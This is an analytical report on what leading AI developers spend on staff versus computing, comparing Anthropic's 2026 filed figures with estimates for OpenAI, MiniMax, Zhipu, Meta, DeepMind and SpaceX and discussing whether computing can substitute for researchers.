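*Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on serving users. Only a minority of the research and development spending went to the final training runs of released models. Cottier and colleagues' method starts from the final run, so it can miss much of a company's computing bill if it allows too little for experiments.

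If Kahn's $2.4 billion figure is right, about 27% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half went to serving customers, close to the 29% that Epoch AI's estimate implies for OpenAI.

The staff share looks different. The calculation below divides staff costs by the total of staff and computing costs. It does this first for the whole company and then without the cost of serving customers, which is closer to what Cottier and colleagues measured.

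| Staff share of staff and computing costs | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole company | 19% | 26% | 15% |
| Without serving customers, all staff | 29% | 33% | 19% |
| Without serving customers, half of staff | 17% | 19% | 10% |

The last row is probably the closest match to the 2024 study, which counted only people who worked on the model, and it is below the study's range in every period. It would have reached 29% in the first half of 2026 only if about 85% of Anthropic's personnel expense had gone toward developing models. In the third quarter, it would have been below 29% even if all personnel expense had gone toward that work.

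The comparison is inexact because Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of single models using the purchase price of hardware, while Anthropic's accounts cover every project, including failed ones, at rental prices that include the cloud provider's profit. Both differences raise computing's share of Anthropic's spending. They are unlikely to explain all of the gap in the third quarter, when Anthropic's computing bill was 4.8 times its level a year earlier. An estimate that people make up a third to a half of the cost of developing a model may have been reasonable for GPT-3 or Gemini Ultra but is much too high for Anthropic in late 2026.

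## How does Anthropic compare with other AI developers?

OpenAI recorded more stock-based compensation per employee in the third quarter of 2026 than Anthropic recorded in total pay per employee. MiniMax, a Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, spends about a sixth as much per person as Anthropic. Company-wide averages for Meta, Google and SpaceX include people who sell advertising or build rockets as well as AI researchers, so they are a poor guide to what AI staff cost.

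### What a fair comparison needs

Anthropic's ratio of computing to staff costs rose from 3.1 in the second quarter of 2026 to 5.8 in the third. Comparing a rival's annual ratio with Anthropic's latest quarter could therefore show a large difference that comes only from the different time periods.

Comparisons also need to cover the same costs. Leaked figures for OpenAI usually cover only stock, while Anthropic's $107,000 a month also includes salaries, benefits and payroll taxes. Stock expense also depends on the accounting rules. US companies don't record stock awards that depend on a listing until they list, but under the international rules that MiniMax follows, a company starts recording them once it expects to list.

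Average headcount would be the best divisor, but few of these companies publish enough counts to calculate it. The table below instead uses the closing or latest count for every company, including Anthropic, so that the bias is at least in the same direction for all of them.

The hardest difference to correct for is the type of business. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of AI developers, counts only the main AI division of a company like Google. According to its documentation, many OpenAI employees work in support roles whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. A recruiter, for example, lowers the average at OpenAI but may not be included in a figure for Google DeepMind. Companies also differ in how much work they outsource.

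Computing costs are also hard to compare. A company that rents chips records the rent as an expense straight away, while one that builds its own data centres pays most of the cost up front and records the expense over several years. The builder's capital spending therefore can't be compared with Anthropic's computing bill.

| Developer and period | Cost per employee-month | Stock share of staff cost | Computing ÷ staff cost |
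| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $107,000 (filed) | 63% (filed) | 5.8, or 3.9 for January–September (filed) |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | $149,000–233,000 (estimated from leaked stock expense) | 73–83% (estimated) | about 4 for January–September (estimated) |
| MiniMax, January–June 2026 | $20,200 (filed) | 41% (filed) | 3–5 (estimated) |
| Zhipu, January–June 2025 | at least $12,000 (filed cost, estimated headcount) | – | 2.7 (filed) |
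| Meta, 2024 | $18,800 for stock only (filed) | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, 2016 | $28,800 (filed) | – | – |

"Filed" means the inputs come from a company's published accounts or prospectus. The result in every row is calculated by dividing the inputs, even where those inputs are filed. SpaceX has no row because it reports its AI business's staff costs together with all other costs.

### OpenAI's stock pay

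OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its figures come from documents it gave to investors. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), the Chinese financial site 金融界's account of Wall Street Journal reporting, puts OpenAI's stock-based compensation at $2.6 billion for the third quarter. Anthropic's was $1.07 billion.

The third quarter was not a freak result. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* gives more than $2.3 billion for January to March, over twice the level of a year earlier. The second quarter can be estimated from two versions of OpenAI's operating loss:

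1. The loss including stock pay was $12.3 billion, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI's Q2 revenue rose 18% sequentially to $6.7 billion*.
2. The adjusted loss, which excludes it, was $10.1 billion, as reported by Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.
3. The difference of $2.2 billion is roughly the stock expense, if OpenAI made no other large adjustments.

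First-quarter figures are consistent with this method. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned* reports an adjusted margin of minus 122%, which is a loss of about $6.95 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion. Subtracting that from the full operating loss of $9.3 billion leaves $2.35 billion, in line with the reported stock expense. OpenAI's total for the nine months was therefore about $7.1 billion, at least twice Anthropic's $3.0 billion to $3.5 billion.

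OpenAI's headcount is less certain than its stock expense. Palazzolo's organisation chart *OpenAI* (2026), last updated in July, gives roughly 4,500 employees. But that number was already months old. Republic World's *OpenAI Plans to Double Workforce to 8,000 by 2026*, relaying the Financial Times, gives it as the starting point for a plan to reach about 8,000 people by the end of the year. The true figure for the summer was probably between 4,500 and 8,000.

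| Assumed OpenAI headcount | Stock per employee-month | Total, if other pay matches Anthropic's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,500 (latest report) | $192,600 | $233,000 |
| 6,250 (halfway to the target) | $138,700 | $179,000 |
| 8,000 (target for the end of 2026) | $108,300 | $149,000 |

The last column adds Anthropic's average of about $40,000 a month for salaries, benefits and payroll taxes. That may be too low for OpenAI. CTech reports that OpenAI pays high salaries and bonuses in addition to stock awards, and that in August 2025 it gave some researchers and engineers one-time bonuses of several million dollars.

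OpenAI's stock expense per person was higher than Anthropic's, even though OpenAI's exact headcount is missing. To match Anthropic's $67,300 a month, OpenAI would have needed nearly 13,000 employees, far more than it planned to have even by December.

The best-known figure for OpenAI is an older one from Fore (2026), *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. That average is for a year of stock pay and equals $125,000 a month. It is based on a projection for 2025 and a staff of about 4,000, which implies a total of $6 billion. According to TechSpot, OpenAI expected the total to grow by about $3 billion a year through 2030. That would bring it to $9 billion in 2026, close to the annual rate of about $9.5 billion in the first nine months. If the projection continues to hold, OpenAI's stock pay will reach about $21 billion in 2030.

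### Does OpenAI pay its staff better?

OpenAI's employees may not end up with more than Anthropic's, even though OpenAI's expense is higher. The expense is based on the stock's value when it was granted, so the comparison leaves out the more than sixfold rise in Anthropic's share price between September 2025 and the listing.

Anthropic's reported spending per employee could also briefly exceed OpenAI's in the fourth quarter if Anthropic records a catch-up charge for awards tied to the listing, even though nobody's pay would have changed.

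OpenAI has made at least one change that brings expense forward. TechSpot reports that the company dropped a rule requiring employees to work for six months before any of their stock vested. Employees who leave within their first six months can now keep stock they would once have forfeited, so OpenAI no longer reverses the expense for it. The effect is probably small next to $2.6 billion a quarter, because the change affects only the first months of each new employee's award.

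The gap between the two companies is even wider relative to revenue. Stock pay equaled 26% of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter and about 6% of Anthropic's. Part of this difference comes from accounting, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners, while Dina notes that OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. If Anthropic deducted its partners' fees, its figure would rise only to about 8%.

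OpenAI's stock expense has been falling as a share of revenue, from about 40% in the first quarter to 33% in the second and 26% in the third. The share fell because revenue grew much faster than the expense, as it did at Anthropic. The expense itself hardly fell in any of those quarters.

### OpenAI's spending on computing

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through a leak. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports total costs of $34 billion, grouped by purpose:

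| OpenAI's costs in 2025 | Total | Paid to Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and development | $19.18 billion | $10.59 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $7.50 billion | $6.05 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $5.73 billion | $0.53 billion |
| General and administrative | $1.57 billion | $0.04 billion |
| Total | $34.0 billion | $17.2 billion |

Microsoft was OpenAI's main supplier of computing, so the $17.2 billion is a reasonable estimate of OpenAI's computing bill. It could be too low because it leaves out other cloud providers, or too high because it may include the share of revenue that OpenAI owes Microsoft. Epoch AI describes OpenAI's commitment to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026 as roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies a similar figure of about $17 billion for 2025.

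OpenAI's staff costs are spread across all four categories, but they were at least the $6 billion of stock pay, so it spent at most 2.9 times as much on computing as on staff. Adding $40,000 a month in other pay for each of 4,000 people lowers the ratio to about 2.2. Anthropic's ratio was 4.3 in the first half of that year, so OpenAI, though larger, spent more on staff relative to computing.

In 2026 the gap seems to have closed. Three-quarters of the $50 billion commitment is $37.5 billion, and OpenAI's staff costs for the nine months were probably between $8.7 billion and $9.4 billion, a ratio of 4.0 to 4.3. The true ratio may be a little lower if OpenAI planned to spend more late in the year. Anthropic's ratio for the same nine months was 3.9. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic's third quarter alone would wrongly make OpenAI look much more staff-heavy.

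Anthropic's computing bill is catching up with OpenAI's in absolute terms too. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023, less than it spent in an average week of the third quarter of 2026.

<br>

### Why Meta's average hides its largest packages

Meta's annual report for 2024 records $16.7 billion of stock-based compensation and 74,067 employees at the end of the year. That comes to about $18,800 per employee per month, little more than a quarter of Anthropic's $67,300. These figures predate Meta's 2025 campaign to recruit AI researchers, so they can serve as a baseline for estimating what the campaign may have added.

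Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made nine-figure offers to some senior researchers, and TechSpot reports that a few reached $1 billion. More than 20 OpenAI employees moved to Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT. According to Kabir, one researcher whose package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion left in September 2026, after a year.

Even sums like these barely change an average across 74,000 people. The table shows how much two hypothetical sets of awards, spread evenly over four years, would add to the average at Meta and at a company of Anthropic's size.

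| Awards, each spread over four years | Added per employee-month at Meta | Added at a company of 5,300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One package of $1 billion | $280 | $3,900 |
| Twenty packages of $200 million | $1,130 | $15,700 |

A single $1 billion pay package would raise Meta's average stock expense by 1.5%, less than an ordinary year's change in its share price could. The same package would noticeably raise Anthropic's average. Meta can therefore have a low average even if it makes the highest individual offers in the industry, and Anthropic's high average doesn't show that it makes any offers of that size.

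A reported package can also differ from what the employee receives. If a $1 billion award vested evenly over four years, someone who left after one year would keep about $250 million, and Meta would record no expense for the rest. Kabir does not give the terms of the actual package, and such offers can include signing bonuses or targets that change these amounts.

Meta also publishes its median pay, including stock, which was about $417,000 for 2024, or $34,800 a month. US rules require most listed companies to publish this figure, so Anthropic should eventually have to publish one too.

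### Google DeepMind and SpaceX

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, is based in London, and its UK company reports staff costs in its accounts. In 2017 The New York Times divided those costs by the number of employees, as reporters later did for Anthropic. DeepMind had spent $138 million on staff in 2016 and had grown to 400 employees, which works out to $345,000 each, or about $28,800 a month.

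Anthropic's figure is 3.7 times DeepMind's, before adjusting for inflation. But DeepMind's figure is ten years old, and Google has since merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, many of whose members worked in California. The London company's accounts therefore no longer cover the whole laboratory.

DeepMind's computing is even harder to isolate. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI computing power, but much of it serves cloud customers and systems that recommend posts or videos. As a first guess, Epoch AI assigns each company's AI laboratory half of that company's computing power. Its estimate for DeepMind ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on one of Nvidia's AI chips. That range alone could make a ratio of computing to staff costs wrong by a factor of 2.5, and the staff costs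 would also have to be estimated.

SpaceX reports its AI business, which includes the former xAI, as a separate segment. According to Fortune (2026), the segment had revenue of $2.6 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so its costs were about $3.9 billion. That total combines staff costs with computing and all other costs. SpaceX's average staff cost per employee would not show what it spends on AI staff, because many of its employees build rockets and the company also runs the satellite internet service Starlink, which brought in $4.29 billion that quarter.

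SpaceX's AI segment also earns income from renting out computing. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites an agreement in SpaceX's prospectus to rent computing to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The full rate comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, which is more than the segment's total revenue from April to June, so the payments must still have been building up. Renting out a data centre takes far fewer people than developing models, so as this income grows, the segment's figures will become a less useful guide to what it costs to employ an AI researcher.

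### MiniMax and Zhipu

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) allow a closer comparison, because building AI models is their main business and both publish accounts. MiniMax makes language and video models. Both companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives staff costs of $68.9 million and 568 full-time employees at the end of June:

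$68.9 million ÷ 568 employees ÷ 6 months ≈ $20,200 per employee-month

By the same method, Anthropic spent between $112,000 and $127,000 per person per month over those six months, depending on its June headcount, which is about six times as much. MiniMax was also growing quickly. If its average headcount was nearer 480, it spent about $23,900 per person per month, but the same correction would also raise Anthropic's figure.

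Stock explains much of the gap. At MiniMax, it made up 41% of staff costs, or about $8,300 per employee per month. Without stock, MiniMax spent about $11,900 a month per person and Anthropic spent roughly $40,000 in the third quarter, so the difference shrinks from sixfold to a little over threefold. Dolphin Research, which analyses listed companies for investors, estimated that MiniMax and a second Chinese developer, presumably Zhipu, spent RMB 65,000 to 85,000 a month per person without stock. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is $9,300 to $12,100, close to MiniMax's filed figure. Dolphin's estimate for MiniMax's research staff was much higher, at about RMB 160,000, or $23,000.

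MiniMax's expense for stock-based pay more than quadrupled in a year, from $6.6 million to $28.2 million, while its other staff costs rose by about 39%. The company went public nine days into the later period. At Anthropic, stock-based pay already made up more than 60% of staff costs before its listing.

For computing, the most detailed figures come from the two prospectuses, as Epoch AI tabulates them:

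| | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Zhipu, January–June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing for research and development | $142 million | $183 million |
| Computing for serving users | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff | $48 million | $72 million |
| Other costs | $86 million | $48 million |
| Computing ÷ staff | 3.8 | 2.7 |

MiniMax's staff figure of $48 million for the first nine months of 2025 may leave out stock pay. The company's later report puts staff costs at $35.9 million for the first half alone, which would leave an implausibly low $12 million for the third quarter. Adding the first half's stock expense to the $48 million lowers the ratio to 3.3, and any stock expense from the third quarter would lower it further.

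MiniMax's ratio of computing to staff costs probably stayed about the same in 2026. The company spent $296.9 million on research and development in the first half of the year, and it attributes the increase mainly to cloud services for training. Even if that amount included all staff costs, $228 million remained for other things, or 3.3 times the staff costs. Adding the $95.8 million cost of sales, much of which pays for running models for customers, raises the ratio to 4.7. Both totals include some spending on things other than computing, so the figures support only a rough ratio of three to five.

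Zhipu's $72 million for six months works out to at least $12,000 per employee per month, because Dolphin Research puts the company's headcount below 1,000. Zhipu's more recent *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows revenue five times as high as a year earlier and research and development expense up by only a third. Revenue has been growing faster than costs there too, although Zhipu still spent more than twice its revenue on research and development.

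Anthropic pays several times as much per person as the Chinese companies, but its computing spending per person is larger by an even wider margin. So in the first half of 2026 it still spent 2.8 times as much on computing as on staff, about the same ratio as Zhipu a year earlier. Per employee per month, MiniMax spent roughly $50,000 on computing in 2025, and Anthropic spent $620,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Chinese developers therefore save much less money from lower pay than from smaller computing budgets.

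### Is Anthropic unusual among companies about to list?

The pay research firm Equilar compiled data on stock pay at 18 large technology companies that went public in the past 25 years, covering the year before each went public. The Wall Street Journal analyzed the data and found, according to TechSpot, that OpenAI's stock pay of $1.5 million per employee was 34 times the typical level and seven times Google's in 2003, adjusted for inflation. These multiples imply stock pay of about $44,000 per employee a year at a typical company and $214,000 at Google.

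At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's stock expense is about $807,000 per employee a year, roughly 18 times the typical level and nearly four times Google's. By this measure, only OpenAI is further from the historical pattern.

The multiples may be somewhat too large. Some of Equilar's examples date from before US rules required companies to count stock options as an expense. If Equilar used the expenses recorded at the time, those earlier examples understate what employees received. But Anthropic would look ordinary only if correcting for this raised the typical figure many times over.

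Measured against revenue, Anthropic looks quite different. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* gives the shares for several companies, to which Anthropic's can be added:

| Company | Stock pay as a share of revenue |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2025 projection | 46.2% |
| Palantir, year before listing | 32.6% |
| Google, year before listing | 14.6% |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 (calculated) | 9–11% |
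| Anthropic, July–September 2026 (calculated) | 6.3% |
| Average of 18 technology companies | about 6% |
| Facebook, year before listing | 5.9% |

The periods do not match exactly. The closest equivalent for Anthropic would be 2025, when its revenue was far smaller and stock compensation was probably a higher share of it. All personnel expense was 46% of revenue in the first half of that year, so stock compensation must have been less than that. Anthropic's share could be close to Palantir's if measured in 2025, but it is close to Facebook's if measured in the latest quarter.

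Both results follow from Anthropic's revenue per employee, which was about $12.8 million a year at the third-quarter rate. A company with the typical stock pay of $44,000 per employee, equal to 6% of revenue, would have had revenue of about $730,000 per employee. Anthropic's stock pay and revenue per employee were each about 17 or 18 times the historical norm.

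## Why is the cost per person so high, and will it stay high?

Anthropic's cost per employee is high mainly because a few companies compete for the same researchers and engineers, and because its stock awards appear to have grown with its valuation. Anthropic can afford this because it spends so much on computing that one engineer's improvement can save more than the cost of employing hundreds of colleagues. Claude now writes most of the company's code, but Anthropic has kept hiring.

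### Do rivals bid up the price of a few people?

AI companies recruit heavily from one another. In June 2026, two senior Google researchers announced their departures within a week of each other, according to *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026). Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, was leaving for OpenAI, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, was leaving for Anthropic.

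Anthropic seems to gain more engineers from its rivals than it loses to them. Fortune (2025) reports that the venture capital firm SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For Google DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to one. Anthropic had also kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

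Fortune (2026) gives newer figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks how many researchers and advanced engineers a company hires for each one who leaves. In 2025 the ratio was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. At DeepMind the ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

Zeki's ratio of hires to departures depends heavily on how fast a company is growing. Suppose two companies each start the year with 1,000 researchers and lose 80 of them. One grows 2.7-fold, roughly as Anthropic's whole workforce did, so it hires 1,780 people, or 22 for every departure. The other grows by 10% and hires 180, or just over two for every departure. Anthropic's ratio of 22 and DeepMind's of 2 could therefore come from equally loyal staff. SignalFire's figures for moves between two companies are better evidence of loyalty, although OpenAI was larger than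 Anthropic and so had more people to lose.

Money alone doesn't stop employees from leaving. OpenAI records more stock pay per employee than Anthropic but had the lowest retention of the three companies, and it may pay more partly because people leave. Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025. Six months later it was losing researchers, at least one of them to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026).

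According to the same article, Chinese start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have built competitive models without recruiting from the same pool of people. That helps explain why MiniMax pays so much less than Anthropic. It also suggests that bidding for those people has pushed American pay above what building a good model requires.

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's list of risks for investors includes Dario Amodei's reputation, which suggests that Anthropic depends on particular people. This is weak evidence about pay, because companies list almost anything that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

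Competition for researchers can't explain the whole average either. Of the more than 500 jobs Anthropic was advertising in August, Fore counts just over 60 in AI research and engineering and 47 in security. Most of the others were for people who have many more possible employers and face many more competitors for each job. Technology hiring as a whole has stalled at 75% of its pre-pandemic level, according to SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026), so the shortage of workers is limited to a few kinds of work.

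### Did Anthropic choose to pay more, or did its share price rise?

A rising share price normally raises the recorded cost only of new awards, and only if Anthropic keeps granting a similar number of shares.

If Anthropic offered every new engineer 100,000 shares, each award would cost about $1.3 million at the September 2025 price of about $13 and $5.9 million at the May 2026 price of $58.90. If it instead offered each engineer $2 million of stock, the cost would be the same on both dates, and the engineer hired later would get fewer shares. A company that keeps offering the same number of shares as its share price rises is therefore choosing to pay more.

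Anthropic's stock awards probably grew. Stock expense rose by $1.9 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and the table shows the estimated increase per person, assuming the workforce grew 2.7-fold.

| Assumption about non-stock costs per person | Stock expense, January–June 2025 | Stock expense, January–June 2026 | Increase per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | $0.12 billion | $2.02 billion | about 6-fold |
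| Up 20% | $0.22 billion | $2.12 billion | about 3.6-fold |

Anthropic's valuation rose about sixfold between March 2025 and February 2026. If Anthropic had kept the dollar value of a typical award constant, stock expense per person would have stayed about level. The estimates suggest that it instead let the value of new awards reflect much of the rise in its share price. A one-time charge from the February tender offer could account for some of the increase in stock expense per person.

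Stock expense stayed roughly flat in the third quarter, which fits this explanation less well unless newer employees received smaller awards or awards tied to the listing.

A valuation alone is a poor guide to stock expense. *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (Rolfes, 2026) used a $965 billion valuation and 5,000 employees to estimate Anthropic's quarterly stock expense at between $500 million and $1.5 billion, a range whose top is three times its bottom. The actual figure was $1.07 billion, near the middle.

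Anthropic also appears to have tried to limit what it paid individuals. In 2025 Amodei refused to match Meta's offers, saying it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached, according to the news site OODA Loop. This policy prevents enormous packages for a few people, but it can also spread high pay more widely, because a raise for one engineer becomes a reason to raise pay for everyone at the same level.

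The rising share price has since made such demands easier to refuse. An engineer who received a $2 million grant in September 2025 still had about 109,000 unvested shares at the listing, worth $9 million at the IPO price. A rival would have to offer the engineer $9 million to make up for losing those shares, while Anthropic still records an expense of $41,700 a month for the grant.

### How much can one employee save?

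Anthropic spends nearly six times as much on computing as on staff, so an employee who makes its computers slightly more efficient can save a great deal. Saving 1% of the third-quarter bill is worth about $99 million:

$9.863 billion × 1% ≈ $98.6 million

$98.6 million ÷ $320,800 per employee for the quarter ≈ 307 employees

The saving would cover the quarterly cost of 307 average employees, almost 6% of the workforce.

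Improvements of this size do happen. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. AlphaEvolve is an AI agent, so engineers may soon share this kind of work with AI.

The same skill is worth much less to a smaller developer. MiniMax spent about $60 million a quarter on computing in 2025, so cutting that by 1% would have saved $600,000 a quarter. Anthropic would save more than 160 times as much from the same improvement, yet it spends only about six times as much per employee. The companies that spend the most on computing can therefore outbid everyone else for such engineers and still save more than they pay them.

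An engineer who saves $99 million will earn far less than that. A colleague might have found the same improvement three months later, so hiring the engineer would have gained Anthropic only one quarter's saving. New chips or a new model design can also make the improvement useless. Some savings are limited too. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that low-level chip software running at 50% efficiency can at most double its efficiency.

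The example justifies very high pay only for people who can change the computing bill and are hard to replace. A purchasing manager who negotiated a 1% discount would save Anthropic as much as the engineer, but far more people can negotiate contracts than can rewrite the software that trains a large model. A payroll accountant barely affects the computing bill. For most jobs like these, Anthropic has to match what other employers pay for the same job, not what an AI researcher could earn at Meta.

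Revenue per employee doesn't explain high pay very well either. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) compares ten large American technology and media companies. Nvidia leads with $7.2 million per employee, followed by Anthropic with $6.6 million and the server maker Supermicro with $5.6 million. Supermicro passes most of its revenue on to its suppliers, which leaves little for pay. Anthropic also passed 58% of its third-quarter revenue on to computing suppliers.

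Staff costs hardly changed in the third quarter, when the computing bill rose by 78%. This suggests that the computing bill doesn't directly determine pay, though pay may adjust slowly. The bill is better seen as a reason Anthropic can afford to match rivals' offers.

### Is AI reducing the need for staff?

By June 2026 Anthropic was merging more than 80% of its production code through Claude, and its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024, according to Rolfes. More code doesn't necessarily mean more useful work, since AI can make programs longer without making them better. But even a much smaller productivity gain would have let Anthropic build its 2024 products with fewer engineers.

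Anthropic instead grew more than fivefold. When each engineer can build more, projects that once cost too much become worth doing, and a company with fast-growing revenue has plenty of such projects. SignalFire found a similar pattern across the technology industry, where many people expected AI to cause a collapse in engineering jobs that has not happened.

Neely says Anthropic is telling investors that its own fast-growing use of Claude compounds the pace of its development. He adds that a company can cut its AI use in an afternoon, which it can't do with wages. This gives Anthropic a reason to meet uncertain new demand by using more AI before it hires more people.

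Anthropic made a stronger claim about research in the November amendment, writing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", Rijo reports. The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and meeting it would trigger additional safety rules. The first version, filed a week earlier, did not include this wording.

Faster research is also central to Anthropic's plan to compete. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

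Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI contributes enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing. In their model, this requires each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and that it has been increasing recently.

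That estimate is consistent with Anthropic's statement, because AI can speed up research dramatically even if Anthropic still needs researchers and new data centres.

Their future pay depends on which tasks AI leaves to them. Suppose a research project has ten steps and AI can do nine of them very quickly. The speed of the project then depends on the tenth, such as choosing which idea to test, and people who do it well become more valuable. Once AI can do that step too, their advantage disappears. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly models research as a set of tasks that all contribute to the result, where the share that only humans can do shrinks as the technology improves.

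### Can more computing replace researchers?

Developers can also replace some researchers' work by running more experiments. A team with plenty of chips can try a hundred versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which three to try. If computing can easily replace researchers in this way, the two are substitutes, and cheaper chips shift spending away from staff. But if progress always takes both a good idea and a large experiment, computing and researchers are complements, and more computing makes good researchers more valuable.

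Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Suppose pay rises by 10% relative to the price of computing:

- If σ is 2, the company uses about 20% more computing per researcher, and the share of its research budget that goes to staff falls.
- If σ is 0.5, it uses only about 5% more, and the staff share rises.

The two inputs are therefore substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Even when they are substitutes, a company may hire more researchers if its total research budget grows fast enough.

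Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and used this equation:

ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + constant

K is research computing, H is the number of employees, w is average pay and r is the price of computing. If companies greatly increased computing per employee when pay rose relative to chip prices, σ is high.

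Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook, and took chip rental prices and the amount of computing used to train each model from Epoch AI. For pay, they used company accounts where they could and filled the gaps with job adverts, salary websites and visa records.

Their main estimate was 2.58, which means that computing and researchers are strong substitutes. Because research on larger AI models needs larger experiments, they also tested a version of their economic model in which what matters is how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best AI models. The estimate fell to −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and large experiments are useful only in combination.

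The two versions of the model give different results because the price of computing is the price of a calculation in the first and the price of a full-size experiment in the second. Suppose the price of a calculation falls by half while the largest models come to need four times as many calculations. Each calculation is 50% cheaper, but a full-size experiment costs twice as much. If a company in this position spends a growing share of its budget on computing, the first version implies that it is buying more of something that became cheaper, while the second implies that it is paying more for something it can't do without.

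Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data:

| Data used | σ for computing in general | σ for experiments near full size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated computing prices, the estimate in the first column fell from 2.58 to just below 1, where computing and researchers are no longer substitutes. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, which overstates the similarity in the first column.

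The second column has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always one-third of the computing used for training. Under that assumption, the number of full-size experiments a company can run never changes, so the data can't show how companies respond to a change in that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

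The one-third ratio is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The estimates of σ would not change if the ratio had been wrong by the same factor every year, but there is no good reason to think the error stayed constant for a decade.

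Work published in 2026 has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They found no data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for research, and they ask the companies to publish this along with their spending on researchers and experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves experiments out of its model but notes that computing power for experiments may strongly complement research labour.

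Even a reliable estimate of σ would not be enough to predict researchers' pay. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did none of the thinking before 2025, so "labour" in their data means people. If AI comes to do the same thinking cheaply, researchers' work will no longer be scarce, and more computing will no longer protect their pay. Strong complementarity would then benefit whoever owns the chips, because experiments would be the bottleneck.

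### What could change the cost after the listing?

The cost per employee could jump in the fourth quarter if Anthropic records a catch-up charge for awards tied to the listing. In 2027 it is more likely to fall than rise, because most of the jobs Anthropic has been advertising are outside research and the expense for existing awards is already fixed.

Stock awards already granted will keep the total high for some time. At the end of September, Anthropic probably had about $13 billion of stock expense still to record. Spread evenly over three years, that is about $1.1 billion a quarter, the same as in the third quarter. This expense would fall if many employees left before their stock vested. Otherwise, Anthropic can lower the average per person only by dividing it among more employees.

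The table shows how three invented changes would affect the average, starting from the press's figure of $106,900.

| Change | Total cost per month | Cost per employee-month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $567 million | $106,900 |
| 2,000 new employees at $60,000 a month each | $687 million | $94,100 |
| AI replaces 1,000 employees who cost $50,000 a month each | $517 million | $120,100 |
| New awards raise stock expense by a quarter | $658 million | $124,200 |

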